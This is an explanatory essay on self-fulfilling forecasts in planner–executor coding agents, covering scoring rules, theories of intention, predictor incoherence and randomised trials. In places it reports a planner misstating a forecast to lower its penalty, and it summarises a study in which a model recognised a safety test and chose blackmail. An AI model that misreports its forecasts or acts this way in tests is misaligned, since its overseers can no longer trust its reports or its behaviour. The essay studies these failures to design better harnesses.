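Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This would stop a planner from adding persuasive text to its forecast. It wouldn't help with the executor that gives up, because that executor responds only to whether the number is above or below 0.5.

### Asking for a forecast of each option

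A forecast can change the outcome even if the executor never sees it, because the team uses it to decide what to do. One remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each option, such as "If you send this bug to executor A, the chance of a fix is 50%." These forecasts still influence which option the team picks, but once the team has chosen, they have no further effect as long as the chosen executor doesn't read them.

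Hudson explains the problem with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the bug queue. Executor A fixes a certain bug 50% of the time and executor B 25%. The team picks the executor with the higher forecast and scores the planner on that executor's result, using the logarithmic score. If the planner is honest, the team picks A and the planner's expected penalty is 0.69. If the planner claims that A has only a 20% chance, the team picks B and the expected penalty falls to 0.56, because B's failures are easier to predict. Executor A never runs, so the log contains no evidence that the planner lied. Othman and Sandholm proved that if the team always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster.

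The team can avoid the problem by making its choice partly random. If it picks the better-looking executor with 95% probability and the other with 5%, and divides each score by the probability of the choice made, the planner's expected total no longer depends on which executor it makes look better. A score from the unlikely choice then counts nineteen times as much as one from the likely choice, which makes the average very noisy. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. The team can commit to this for ordinary bugs, where the worst result is usually a wasted run, but probably not for a change to a customer's live database.

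### Making planners compete

Hudson's own solution uses at least two forecasters and pays each one for beating the others. With two planners and the Brier score, the first planner's reward for the executor that the team actually used is

$$(p_2-y)^2-(p_1-y)^2$$

and the second planner's reward is the same amount with the opposite sign. Steering the team towards a predictable executor now gains nothing, because it makes the task equally easy for both planners and the benefit cancels.

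The team also needs a rule for choosing an executor when the planners disagree. In one version, it takes the more favourable forecast for each executor and then picks the best. If the first planner claims 20% for A and the second honestly says 50%, the team still picks A, and the first planner loses 0.09 on average. If both claim 20%, the team picks B and both earn zero, but either could gain 0.09 by switching to the truth. A planner also loses by overstating B. If it claims 60% for B, the team picks B, and the planner loses about 0.12 to a rival that says 25%.

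Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game, the team picks the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and all planners forecast that option accurately. The planners have no strict incentive to forecast the other options honestly, though doing so doesn't hurt them. Hudson also proves that, among rules that don't favor particular outcomes, options or forecasters, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so a team is unlikely to get the right incentives by accident.

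The proof assumes that every forecaster has access to the true probabilities, which no real planner has. Two planners that make the same mistake both score zero, and shared mistakes were common among the three models in Kaddour and colleagues' coding tests. The team would therefore need to keep the ordinary Brier score alongside the competitive one. It would also need at least twice as many forecasts.

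Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated decision-maker with its own preferences then chose an action based on the predictions. Hudson deliberately let each network learn from its influence on that choice during training. Networks trained without competition became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and results kept improving. Competition also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different versions of the same network did this faster than only removing the incentive to manipulate. Hudson didn't test language-model planners, so these results may not apply to them.

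### Do agents' expectations of each other converge?

A planner and an executor might in theory reach a fixed point by reasoning about each other. Economists often assume that people do this when the value of joining something depends on how many others join. *When Machines Meet Each Other* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which six scholars decide whether to attend a conference. Scholar $i$ gains $i$ from the trip plus 0.5 for each other scholar who attends, and pays 4.4. If everyone expects scholars 3 to 6 to attend, exactly those four will find it worthwhile, so the expectation comes true.

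Liu and colleagues ran a larger version with 50 GPT-5 agents. Each agent had a different private value for joining and predicted how many would join at a given price. They set six prices, with equilibrium numbers of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 participants, and tested both a weak and a strong benefit from others joining. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the agents' forecasts and the equilibrium.

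| Information and order of prices | Weak benefit | Strong benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising prices, shortest to longest history | 6.2 to 2.2 | 11.1 to 5.2 |
| Falling prices, shortest to longest history | 9.0 to 2.5 | 17.2 to 5.0 |
| Swings that get smaller, shortest to longest history | 15.9 to 6.5 | 18.7 to 13.9 |
| Swings that get larger, shortest to longest history | 17.2 to 4.3 | 18.7 to 9.1 |

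An agent that always answered 25 would have had an error of 17.1, so some of these groups did no better than a constant guess. Without history, the agents expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, and they disagreed with one another. Seeing earlier rounds helped, especially when prices moved steadily in one direction, but the forecasts never fully matched the equilibrium. Errors were larger when agents benefited strongly from others' participation, which is when each agent's choice depends most on how many others it expects to participate.

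The experiment measures distance from the theoretical equilibrium rather than from the number of agents that joined, so an agent that correctly expected the others to reason badly would count as wrong. The price also changed every round, so the agents could not settle at one price, as a planner might after many similar bugs. GPT-5 is an old model by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may do better.

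Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a planner and an executor to reach an accurate shared forecast by reasoning. For the bug queue, hiding the success forecast from the executor is simpler. If the executor has to see it, the team should estimate $f$ from runs with different announced forecasts, then choose the fixed point at which the executor resolves the most bugs.

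## Agents that act on a prediction of their own later actions

Sometimes the same model plans and executes. It reads the leap-year bug report, writes "I'll run the whole test suite before I finish" and continues with that sentence in its context. The sentence may be a forecast, which should reflect how often the model has run the suite on similar bugs. It may also be a decision, which doesn't need that kind of evidence. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much the two differ.

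### Is an intention a belief?

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe compared a shopper's list with an identical list written by a detective who follows the shopper. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the difference appears when the list and the basket don't match, because the detective corrects the list while the shopper corrects the basket. A forecast is like the detective's list, and an intention is like the shopper's.

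David Velleman argued in 1989 that an intention is a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), he defined it as an expectation that makes itself true, comes from a desire for it to be true, and represents itself as having these two features. In his account, the expectation makes itself true because people have a general desire to know what they are doing, and someone who expects to walk to the shop can satisfy that desire by walking there.

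The definition must include the desire for the expectation to come true. Holton (2009), in *Velleman on Intention*, describes an insomniac who realises that his belief that he won't fall asleep is keeping him awake. His belief makes itself true, but we wouldn't say he intends to stay awake.

Marušić and Schwenkler defend a later version, in which an intention is a belief that rests on practical reasoning. They use Anscombe's example of a student who says "I am going to fail this exam". Her statement is an estimate if she says it because she hasn't revised, but an intention if she says it because she sees some point in failing. The same test applies when an executor says "I'll run the whole test suite". A reader of the log can check whether the model supports this statement with past runs or with reasons for running the suite.

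One objection to the belief view is that people can intend things they don't believe they will do. In Donald Davidson's example, a man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making them intentionally without knowing whether he is succeeding. Defenders can reply that he only intends to try, or that an intention needs only partial confidence.

Paul Grice objected that if deciding is a way of forming a belief, it is licensed wishful thinking, because the belief comes before the evidence. Velleman answers that a person may form a belief if they know it will be true once they hold it. Antill (2016) goes further in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, arguing that when a belief is self-fulfilling, we ought to believe whatever would be best if true. For the executor that gives up when its announced chance of success is below one half, 0.1 and 0.8 were both accurate forecasts,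 and by Antill's rule the forecast should be 0.8.

Rae Langton doubts that people can form beliefs this way, or that they should. Holton illustrates the first doubt with a card in a box. The card is whatever colour you believe it is, and it's hard to see how you could come to believe that it is red.

Michael Bratman's objection to Velleman's theory seems the most relevant to language models. If a general drive makes people confirm their expectations, then someone who expects to trip over a step should feel some pressure to trip. Velleman has to explain why predictions of one's own failures don't work like intentions. In a language model, they might. "I'll run the suite" and "I'll probably forget to run the suite" both become part of the context, and either could make the behaviour it describes more likely.

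### Commitments and when to drop them

In his own account, from 1987, Bratman treats intentions as parts of plans, and plans as commitments that control later conduct and resist reconsideration. He doesn't require the agent to believe it will succeed. According to *Two teleological creation myths*, such a commitment ends deliberation about the goal and starts reasoning about the means. It also has to be compatible with the agent's other intentions, and it lets other people rely on what the agent will do. For example, an executor that has decided to edit the script that generates the date parser can stop comparing options and work out how to regenerate the file.

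Bratman denied that a decision adds a reason for the chosen action. If it did, a foolish decision could add enough reason to justify acting on it. He instead defended the habit of sticking to plans by its long-run benefits. Critics reply that either those benefits give a reason for each planned action, so foolish decisions can again justify themselves, or it is sometimes rational to follow an irrational pattern of reasoning. An executor with an old plan in its context likewise needs to avoid treating the plan's presence there as evidence that the plan is good.

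Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's idea into a logic for artificial agents by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. Write $B(x)$ for "the agent believes $x$", $g$ for the goal and $q$ for the reason behind it. The rule is then roughly

$$\text{drop } g \;\Rightarrow\; B(g)\ \text{ or }\ B(\text{never } g)\ \text{ or }\ B(\text{not } q)$$

An executor committed to fixing the leap-year bug keeps working until it believes that it has fixed the bug, that nobody can fix it, or that the fix is no longer needed, for example because the team has retired the calendar program. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* calls a commitment fanatical if the agent gives it up only under the first two conditions.

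A commitment differs most clearly from a forecast when success becomes less likely. Suppose the chance of a fix falls from 80% to 20% halfway through the run. A forecaster should report the new number at once, but a committed agent carries on because a fix is still possible. If the team wants expensive, unpromising runs to stop, it has to add that rule to the harness. The harness also has to run the tests, because whether an agent may drop its goal depends only on what it believes. An executor that wrongly thinks its patch works can stop without breaking its commitment.

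### Actions as beliefs that make themselves likelier

A 2026 essay, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, applies something close to Velleman's view to language models. It describes a model as a predictor through and through, with no separate reward or utility function. An action is then a belief that becomes more likely to be true if the predictor holds it:

$$P(x \mid \text{the predictor believes } x) > P(x)$$

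The belief "I grab that glass of water" is an action for someone who reliably grabs the glass whenever they believe they will. A goal is a belief that the agent thinks is probable and whose truth depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" isn't a goal because it doesn't depend on the agent's actions, and "I will freeze" isn't one because the agent thinks it's unlikely.

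The essay's main evidence is a Google DeepMind study of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a test scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It behaved unethically more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, and less often when it took it for a trap. In one case, it noted that it was in a safety test and that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". A predictor that continues the most coherent story would be this sensitive to the kind of story it is in, but an agent with stable preferences about blackmail shouldn't be. Self-prediction is therefore a reasonable explanation, but the study doesn't test it. The behaviour could also arise without self-prediction if the model learned in training that games and puzzles reward behaviour that would be wrong elsewhere.

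The simple definition, which counts anything that becomes more likely when the agent believes it as an action, is too broad. "I will be hydrated" meets it, but being hydrated is a consequence of drinking, not an action. To fix this, the essay's appendix proposes counting only the smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the predictor's other beliefs affect its behaviour. But the insomniac's belief also meets the simple definition, and so does an executor's forecast of its own failure if that forecast makes it give up. Without something like Velleman's desire condition, the definition can't distinguish an agent's actions from things that happen to it because it expects them.

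The essay acknowledges other gaps. Few future Olympic medallists initially thought they would win, so under the definition winning wasn't yet their goal. The essay suggests that a strong bias towards one belief forces beliefs about diet and training to adapt to it, but there is no full mathematical model of this. The definition also doesn't settle which action a model believed it would take if it gives "run the suite" 60% and "stop here" 40%, and the sampler picks "stop here".

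### The three-card game

Describing an agent's actions as predictions doesn't specify whose actions the model is predicting. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that, depending on whose actions the model predicts, an agent can play badly even if its predictions are perfect.

In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. The best first choice is therefore a diamond, as long as the player follows it with two more.

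A model trained on players who choose at random will play a diamond one time in three when asked for the first card of a winning game. Out of 800 random games, 400 start with a diamond, and 100 of those win, because only a quarter continue with two more diamonds. The other 400 start with a heart, and 200 of those win. Diamonds therefore start 100 of the 300 winning games.

That correctly describes the random players, but it is a poor choice for the model. If the model played a diamond first, it would always play two more, because every winning game that starts with a diamond continues that way. The model chooses its first card as if a random player will choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. More data from the same players doesn't help, since the model already predicts them perfectly.

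Retraining the model on its own successful games helps. In 300 games, the model starts with a diamond 100 times and wins all of them, and starts with a heart 200 times and wins 100. Half of its wins start with a diamond, so a model trained on those wins starts with a diamond half the time. Each further round doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond wins twice as often as a heart.

| Player | Diamond first | Games won |
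|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 38% |
| Model asked for a winning game | 1/3 | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 83% |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 90% |

In general, write $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ for the probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$ after $k$ rounds, and $R=1$ for a win. Each round replaces the policy with its own winning choices:

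$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) = P_{\pi_k}(a\mid s, R=1)$$

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to an optimal policy if the original players gave every action a nonzero probability in every situation. This condition fails if the harness always takes the model's most likely card instead of sampling. The model then plays a heart every time and never produces a winning game that starts with a diamond, so retraining will not change its first card.

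A policy's incoherence is the total distance between $\pi_k$ and $\pi_{k+1}$ over all situations, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Incoherence is 1.44 for the random players, excluding positions from which nobody can win. It is already down to 0.06 for the model asked for a winning game, because that model always plays the second and third diamonds correctly.

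This measure is flawed because it counts any policy that retraining would improve as incoherent, even in a game with only one move, where there are no later actions to mispredict. In *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) therefore compare a policy with one that chooses actions according to how well they turn out if the original policy makes the later choices. In one version, the player chooses each card in proportion to its chance of winning. If a player correctly expects to follow a diamond with two more, a diamond wins every time and a heart half the time, so the player chooses a diamond two times in three, which is coherent but not optimal.

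Karwowski and Douglas also prove that retraining never lowers the expected return. And when actions have certain consequences, they show that it has the same effect as giving the reward more weight. In the card game, $k$ rounds (counting the first request for a winning game) are equivalent to asking the original model for a sequence of cards that would win $k$ times in a row:

$$P(\text{diamond first}) = \frac{2^k}{2^k+4}$$

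This gives 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, as in the table. A team can therefore choose between retraining a model once and doing more selection among its attempts at every run. The two options are not equivalent when chance affects an action's outcome.

Douglas and colleagues used noughts and crosses to test retraining a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of play and takes the desired result as part of its input. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against a random opponent, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5, its average score when it moved first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after the first retraining and 0.83 after the second. When it moved second, the score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there.

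The measured incoherence didn't follow the same pattern. In games where the model moved first, it fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it means the experiment can't show that lower incoherence caused the better scores. The model may simply have learned from seeing more good games.

### Taking a guess as evidence

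Douglas and colleagues describe a second error, which makes a model too confident instead of too cautious. They take it from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues, who called it auto-suggestive delusion.

Suppose a trader has private information about whether a share will rise or fall, and always makes a profit by buying before rises and selling before falls. A model learns from her trades but never sees the information. It correctly learns that she buys half the time, and that a profit follows whenever she buys. When the model itself produces "buy", it does so without the information, so it makes a profit only half the time. But it still predicts a profit with certainty, because it treats its own action as if it were based on the trader's information.

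The mistake is easy to see in symbols. Let $o$ be the hidden information. The model learns the first of these quantities, but its own actions lead to the second:

$$\sum_o P(\text{profit}\mid a,o)\,P(o\mid a) \qquad\qquad \sum_o P(\text{profit}\mid a,o)\,P(o)$$

The chance of a rise is 1 when the expert buys, but still 1/2 when the model buys. Douglas and colleagues measure the potential for delusion by how much the expert's actions depend on what the record leaves out. For the trader, this is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

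The same thing could happen with a fact in a language model. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Its context now contains the name, written the way people usually write when they know the answer, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author. In the bug queue, an executor might write "The crash comes from the time-zone setting" before opening any file. Engineers usually investigate before writing such a sentence, so the executor could continue as if it had done so too and spend its remaining steps on time zones. A simple precaution is to have the executor cite the tool output that supports each diagnosis and label unsupported diagnoses as guesses.

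Retraining on real outcomes removes this error too, as long as the hidden facts vary independently of the model's choices. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock with 15 switches. Ten had the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five changed between games. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so a model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open once the model had flipped the last switches, even though it was guessing.

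Retraining mainly made the model's forecast more accurate. The KL divergence between the predicted and true chances of the lock opening fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of games in which the model opened the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining couldn't supply the missing digits. Learning from the experts still helped, since a model trained only on random flips opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

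### Models trained by reinforcement learning

Today's agents have had a lot of training on their own actions, the remedy Douglas and colleagues propose. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to retraining on successful games, because it makes the actions in successful runs more likely. Both errors should therefore be weaker on the kinds of task a model has practised. But the proofs cover small games with a finite number of situations, and neither paper tested a language model.

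Reinforcement learning may also work least well where incoherence is worst. Karwowski and Douglas cite research by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the action that looks best under random later play is also the best action overall. In the three-card game, these are different actions. In 140 small random problems, Karwowski and Douglas found more incoherence where the two actions differed more often, but the correlation was modest (0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.53).

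In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of language models' next-word predictions, which is low when a model gives most of the probability to a few words. Five models trained as assistants all had lower entropy when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, showed almost no difference.

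The assistants also seemed to settle on a topic before writing. When asked to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, an assistant named the same food in far more of its 50 attempts than the base model did. When the researchers started its answer with a different food, its later predictions became less certain. This looks a little like a commitment in Bratman's sense, and it suggests that the model has some information about what it will do next.

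However, recognising one's own text is a much weaker ability than knowing how well one will act ten steps later. It also doesn't require training on one's own actions. In OLMo 3, a model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after training on prepared examples, and reinforcement learning only strengthened it. Asvin G. and Lindsey used short prompts and models well behind the frontier. They don't know what happens in agent runs, where the model's own text alternates with files and tool output.

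A result on longer tasks is closer to the three-card game. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models, including larger ones, make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, possibly because they treat the errors as evidence of a careless author and predict more of the same. Qwen3 models did not do this with thinking turned on, even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. They still did it with thinking turned off, so reasoning before each answer probably matters as well as training. The task was simple, combining a dictionary lookup with a running sum. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models kept a count more reliably when they only had to add one each time.

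Incoherence alone would make a model too pessimistic about its later actions, but the coding agents described earlier gave forecasts of success that were far too high. Both could be true, because the probability a model states may differ from the one that guides its choices. Still, a team shouldn't assume that its executor is too cautious.

The same mistake can arise between a separate planner and executor when the team upgrades the executor. Suppose a quick patch fixes a certain kind of bug half the time with any executor, while rewriting the script works only if two later steps both go right. The old executor got each step right half the time, so a rewrite had a 25% chance of working. The new one gets each step right 90% of the time, which raises that chance to 81%. A planner that relies on the old executor's record will keep choosing the quick patch unless the team assigns some rewrites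 anyway.

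## Testing whether a forecast caused the behaviour

Suppose the planner has been showing its forecasts to the executor. The log contains 100 bugs that the planner gave an 80% chance of being fixed, of which the executor fixed 68, and 100 that it gave a 20% chance, of which the executor fixed 32. The planner may be good at telling easy bugs from hard ones, in which case hiding the forecasts would change nothing. Or the bugs may all be equally hard, and the executor does worse when it reads a low number. Both explanations fit the log, and collecting more bugs in the same way won't show which is right. The team has to show the executor randomly chosen numbers, so that the number it reads doesn't depend on how hard the bug is.

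### A randomised trial

The trial runs each bug six times and varies only what the executor reads about its prospects.

1. The planner writes the plan, the forecast and the facts behind the forecast, such as "a script generates the date-parsing file". The harness logs all three before the trial starts.
2. For each bug, the harness makes six fresh copies of the repository and assigns them at random to the six groups in the table below. Every group then contains the same bugs, so the hard ones can't collect in one group.
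3. The harness puts the forecast in the same place in each prompt, in the same words, and changes only the number. The plan, tools, model version and step limit stay fixed. If promising bugs also got more steps, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the number from the effect of the steps.
4. The team's tests decide each result. If a person or a model has to judge some of the runs, they don't see the forecast.
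5. The team counts every run in its original group, even if the executor crashed or never mentioned the number. Dropping the runs that seemed to ignore the forecast would bring back the problem that the random assignment solved.

Here are invented results for 100 bugs, with one run of each bug per group. The planner's real forecasts average 70%.

| Group | What the executor reads besides the plan | Bugs fixed |
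|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Nothing | 50 |
| Facts only | The facts behind the forecast | 60 |
| Real forecast | The facts and the planner's forecast for this bug | 62 |
| Another bug's forecast | The facts and a forecast the planner made for a different bug | 61 |
| Altered to 20% | The facts and "20%" | 32 |
| Altered to 80% | The facts and "80%" | 68 |

The last two groups answer the main question. Raising the number from 0.2 to 0.8 raised the success rate by 36 percentage points, so the average slope is

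$$\frac{0.68-0.32}{0.8-0.2}=0.6$$

The standard error of the 36-point difference is $\sqrt{2\times0.68\times0.32/100}$, or 6.6 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 23 to 49 points, and dividing by 0.6 gives an interval for the slope of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. This calculation treats the runs as independent. Because both groups contain the same bugs, the true interval is probably somewhat narrower, which the team can check by resampling whole bugs. The planner's skill can't explain the difference, because the numbers the executor read didn't depend on the bug.

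Most of the benefit of a real forecast comes from the facts given with it. Runs with the real forecast did 12 points better than runs with nothing, and the facts alone account for 10 of those points. For example, knowing that a script generates the parser file helps the executor whatever number the forecast gives. The facts-only group is a valid comparison only if its facts don't restate the forecast, so the harness should leave out statements like "You fixed 8 of the last 10 bugs like this", which amount to predictions.

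A forecast made for a different bug serves as a placebo, since it is the same kind of number but is unrelated to the current bug. In this example, the placebo worked as well as the real forecast, so the executor seems to respond to the number without benefiting from its accuracy.

Detecting these smaller differences requires a much larger trial. With 100 runs per group, each difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so even the 12-point benefit could be chance. The team would need about 390 runs per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. At $5 a run, the six-group trial above costs $3,000 and the larger one about $11,700. A team that only wants to know whether the number matters can run just the two altered groups.

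Two forecasts are also too few to show the shape of $f(p)$, the chance of success after announcing $p$. If $f$ is a straight line, the accurate announcement here is 0.5, with a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.66. But the executor described earlier gives up when the forecast is below one half, so it fixes 10% of bugs after a low forecast and 80% otherwise. This trial would give it an average slope of 1.17, although its success rate doesn't change between forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8. Adding groups at 0.4 and 0.6 would reveal the jump.

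The same method works for forecasts of behaviour. To test whether the forecast "the executor will run the whole test suite, 90%" causes the test run, the harness can show the executor 90% in some runs and 10% in others, and count how often it runs the whole suite after its last edit. Counting steps and tokens is useful in any version of the trial, because a low forecast might cause harm by making the executor stop early, which a separate rule in the harness could prevent.

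### Outcomes that never appear

The trial has to include bugs that the planner expects the executor to fail on. In ordinary use, bugs with a forecast below 30% go to a person instead of the executor, so the log has no evidence of whether those forecasts were right. A wrong forecast can therefore go undetected even if the executor never sees any forecasts.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for the evaluation come from the decision system that people want to improve. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only by granting bail.

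Refitting the planner only to observed outcomes can make its forecasts worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a small example, adapted here to the bug queue. Nine bugs in ten are in old code, the rest are in new code, and the executor would fix every one. The planner's forecasting model has a single setting $\theta$, which can't be negative. It forecasts that the executor will fix a bug in new code with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a bug in old code with probability $1/(1+e^{\theta})$, so raising one forecast lowers the other. The executor receives only bugs with a forecast of at least 50%.

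Whenever $\theta$ is positive, the executor attempts only the bugs in new code. It fixes all of them, so refitting pushes $\theta$ to its upper limit. If that limit is 3, the planner ends up forecasting a 95% chance of success for new code and 5% for old code.

| Data | Best setting | Logarithmic score at $\theta=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bugs that ran | 3 | 0.05 |
| All bugs | 0 | 2.75 |

The planner looks nearly perfect in the team's log, but it forecasts a 5% chance of success for nine tenths of the bugs, all of which would get fixed. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.69. A real planner is more flexible than a model with one setting, so its forecasts needn't be this wrong, but its log could look just as good. The forecasts in this example don't affect how the executor works, so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes.

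The executor should still get a random sample of the rejected bugs. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) shows that decisions with some randomness can produce the data needed to learn the best policy, while a fixed threshold may not. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives a stronger warning that a fixed threshold could leave later policies worse than they could be.

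Suppose 50 of this month's bugs have forecasts below 30%, with an average of 15%. The harness picks ten of them at random for the executor, which fixes six. If each bug had a 15% chance of being fixed, six or more fixes would happen only about once in 700 months. These ten runs represent five bugs each, so the team should give each one five times the weight of an ordinary run when calculating the planner's Brier score.

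Some bugs are too risky for this, such as those that need a change to a customer's live database. The team can still state the range of possible results. If the executor fixed 49 of the 70 bugs it received, and 30 never ran, its success rate over all 100 would have been between 49% and 79%. Valdrighi and colleagues build a training method on the same idea. It sets upper and lower limits on each unseen case's chance of success and fits the model to the worst case within those limits. The error has an upper bound, which shrinks as the limits tighten or as fewer outcomes are missing.

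Which outcomes are missing depends on the system. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), a language model answers some questions itself and passes others to experts. The correct answer becomes known only for the questions it passes on, so the unchecked cases are the ones in which the model was confident. A bug queue would have the same gap if people reviewed only the patches that the planner doubted.

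Stopping a run early hides its outcome too. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) explains that restarting a coding run helps only if the new attempt is more likely than the old one to solve the task within the remaining budget. The paper compared two matched sets of restarts, one triggered when a monitor predicted failure and the other triggered at random. The monitor beat random restarts by at most 2 percentage points, and that gain came from choosing which tasks to stop on, not from recognising which attempts at a task were going badly. Without the random restarts for comparison, a reader could have credited the monitor with every restarted run that succeeded.

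### What published trials have tested

As of early December 2026, no published trial seems to have randomly varied the success forecast an executor reads and then measured the executor's results over full runs. The size of the effect in a real planner–executor system is therefore unknown, and the slope of 0.6 above is only an illustration. Several experiments cover part of the question.

*Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test in a complete system. One agent answers part of a question and passes its answer to a second agent, along with the probability that the answer is right. The researchers hid that probability or replaced it with random values, left everything else unchanged, and found that the second agent's decisions depended on it. Unlike a planner's forecast, which describes what the executor itself is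 about to achieve, this probability describes the first agent's work, so a low value gives the second agent a useful reason to check that work. Training had also rewarded the second agent for using the probability, so the result is weak evidence about an executor without such training.

Their training method contains a cheap test that a team could borrow. After a run, the harness replaces the number with a note that it is unavailable and asks the same model how likely it would have been to write each token $z_t$ of the same trajectory:

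$$\Delta_t=\log P(z_t\mid \text{prompt with number},\,z_{<t})-\log P(z_t\mid \text{prompt without it},\,z_{<t})$$

Large values mark the places where the executor's text depended on the number. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities but no new runs. It can't show whether the run would have ended differently, because it leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged.

In a related comparison, *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in every model tested, later parts of the system were less overconfident when they received a signal about how uncertain the earlier parts were.

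The most direct evidence that a pessimistic statement can hurt performance does not separate the effect of the statement from that of advice to give up. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) put the same short prefixes in front of tasks such as coding, summarising and creative writing. One prefix began "This task is likely too difficult for you" and went on to advise the model that there was no point in trying hard. In all five models, answers after this prefix were shorter, and a judge model rated their effort and quality lower. However, a model trained to follow instructions may simply have followed the advice. Testing the forecast and the advice in separate prefixes would have distinguished their effects. The models, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old.

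*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a better-controlled trial of a different kind of text, the lessons that agents write after a run for use in later ones. In each of 256 invented settings, an agent could use either of two tools, one more reliable. When the better tool failed by chance and a model wrote a lesson about it, readers of that lesson chose the worse tool for the next run 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for readers of an irrelevant note. Asking the lesson's writer to consider whether the original decision had been sound reduced the rate to 7.5%, and allowing the writer to recommend no change reduced it to 3.1%. A forecast based on one unlucky run could mislead an executor in the same way, although the models in this trial only named a tool and didn't carry out the work.

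A null result from a related experiment can help a team choose its sample size. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested whether a coding agent's closing message persuades a judge model to accept a bad patch. The judge saw the patch alone, the patch with the agent's own message, or the patch with the same agent's message about another bug, the same placebo as in the invented trial. On about 820 failed patches per judge, the agent's own message changed the acceptance rate by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 points for three judges. All three intervals included zero, and the highest upper bound was 3.5 points. A trial of this size can therefore rule out a large effect. However, the null result may not apply to forecasts, because an executor that reads a forecast at the start has many more chances to act on it than a judge reading a finished patch.

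A prediction can change people's behaviour through its consequences. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) had 201 people play five rounds of Newcomb's problem, in which a player takes either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box with a small guaranteed prize. In the standard version, the closed box contains a large prize only if a predictor expected the player to take it alone. For half the players, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and the number of them taking only the closed box fell over the rounds. The paper calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. But players who keep finding the closed box empty have a good practical reason to take both, whatever they think of the AI. A bug-queue trial would have the same flaw if a low forecast also reduced the executor's step limit.

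### Fixing an earlier answer

When the executor forecasts its own behaviour, as in "I'll run the whole test suite before I finish", the harness can't assign what the executor will write, but it can insert the sentence into the executor's output and let the run continue from there.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, used this method on 22 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. (This is Marcus Armstrong, not the co-author of *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*.) He wrote six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The model saw one question, followed by an answer that he had inserted as its own, and then a second question about the same thing. For each of 3,600 pairs of questions, he measured

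$$\kappa=\ell(\text{second answer}\mid \text{first}=\text{Yes})-\ell(\text{second answer}\mid \text{first}=\text{No})$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds of answering yes. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so nothing else can explain a difference in the second answer.

Changing one word moved the probability of a yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the remaining model, which was very small. The direction of the effect also varied between models. In one model, a first yes made a second yes more likely for every pair, but in another it did so for only 12% of pairs. A negative effect isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone who says that chess is a sport should be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But all the models answered the same questions, so the questions can't explain why the models differ.

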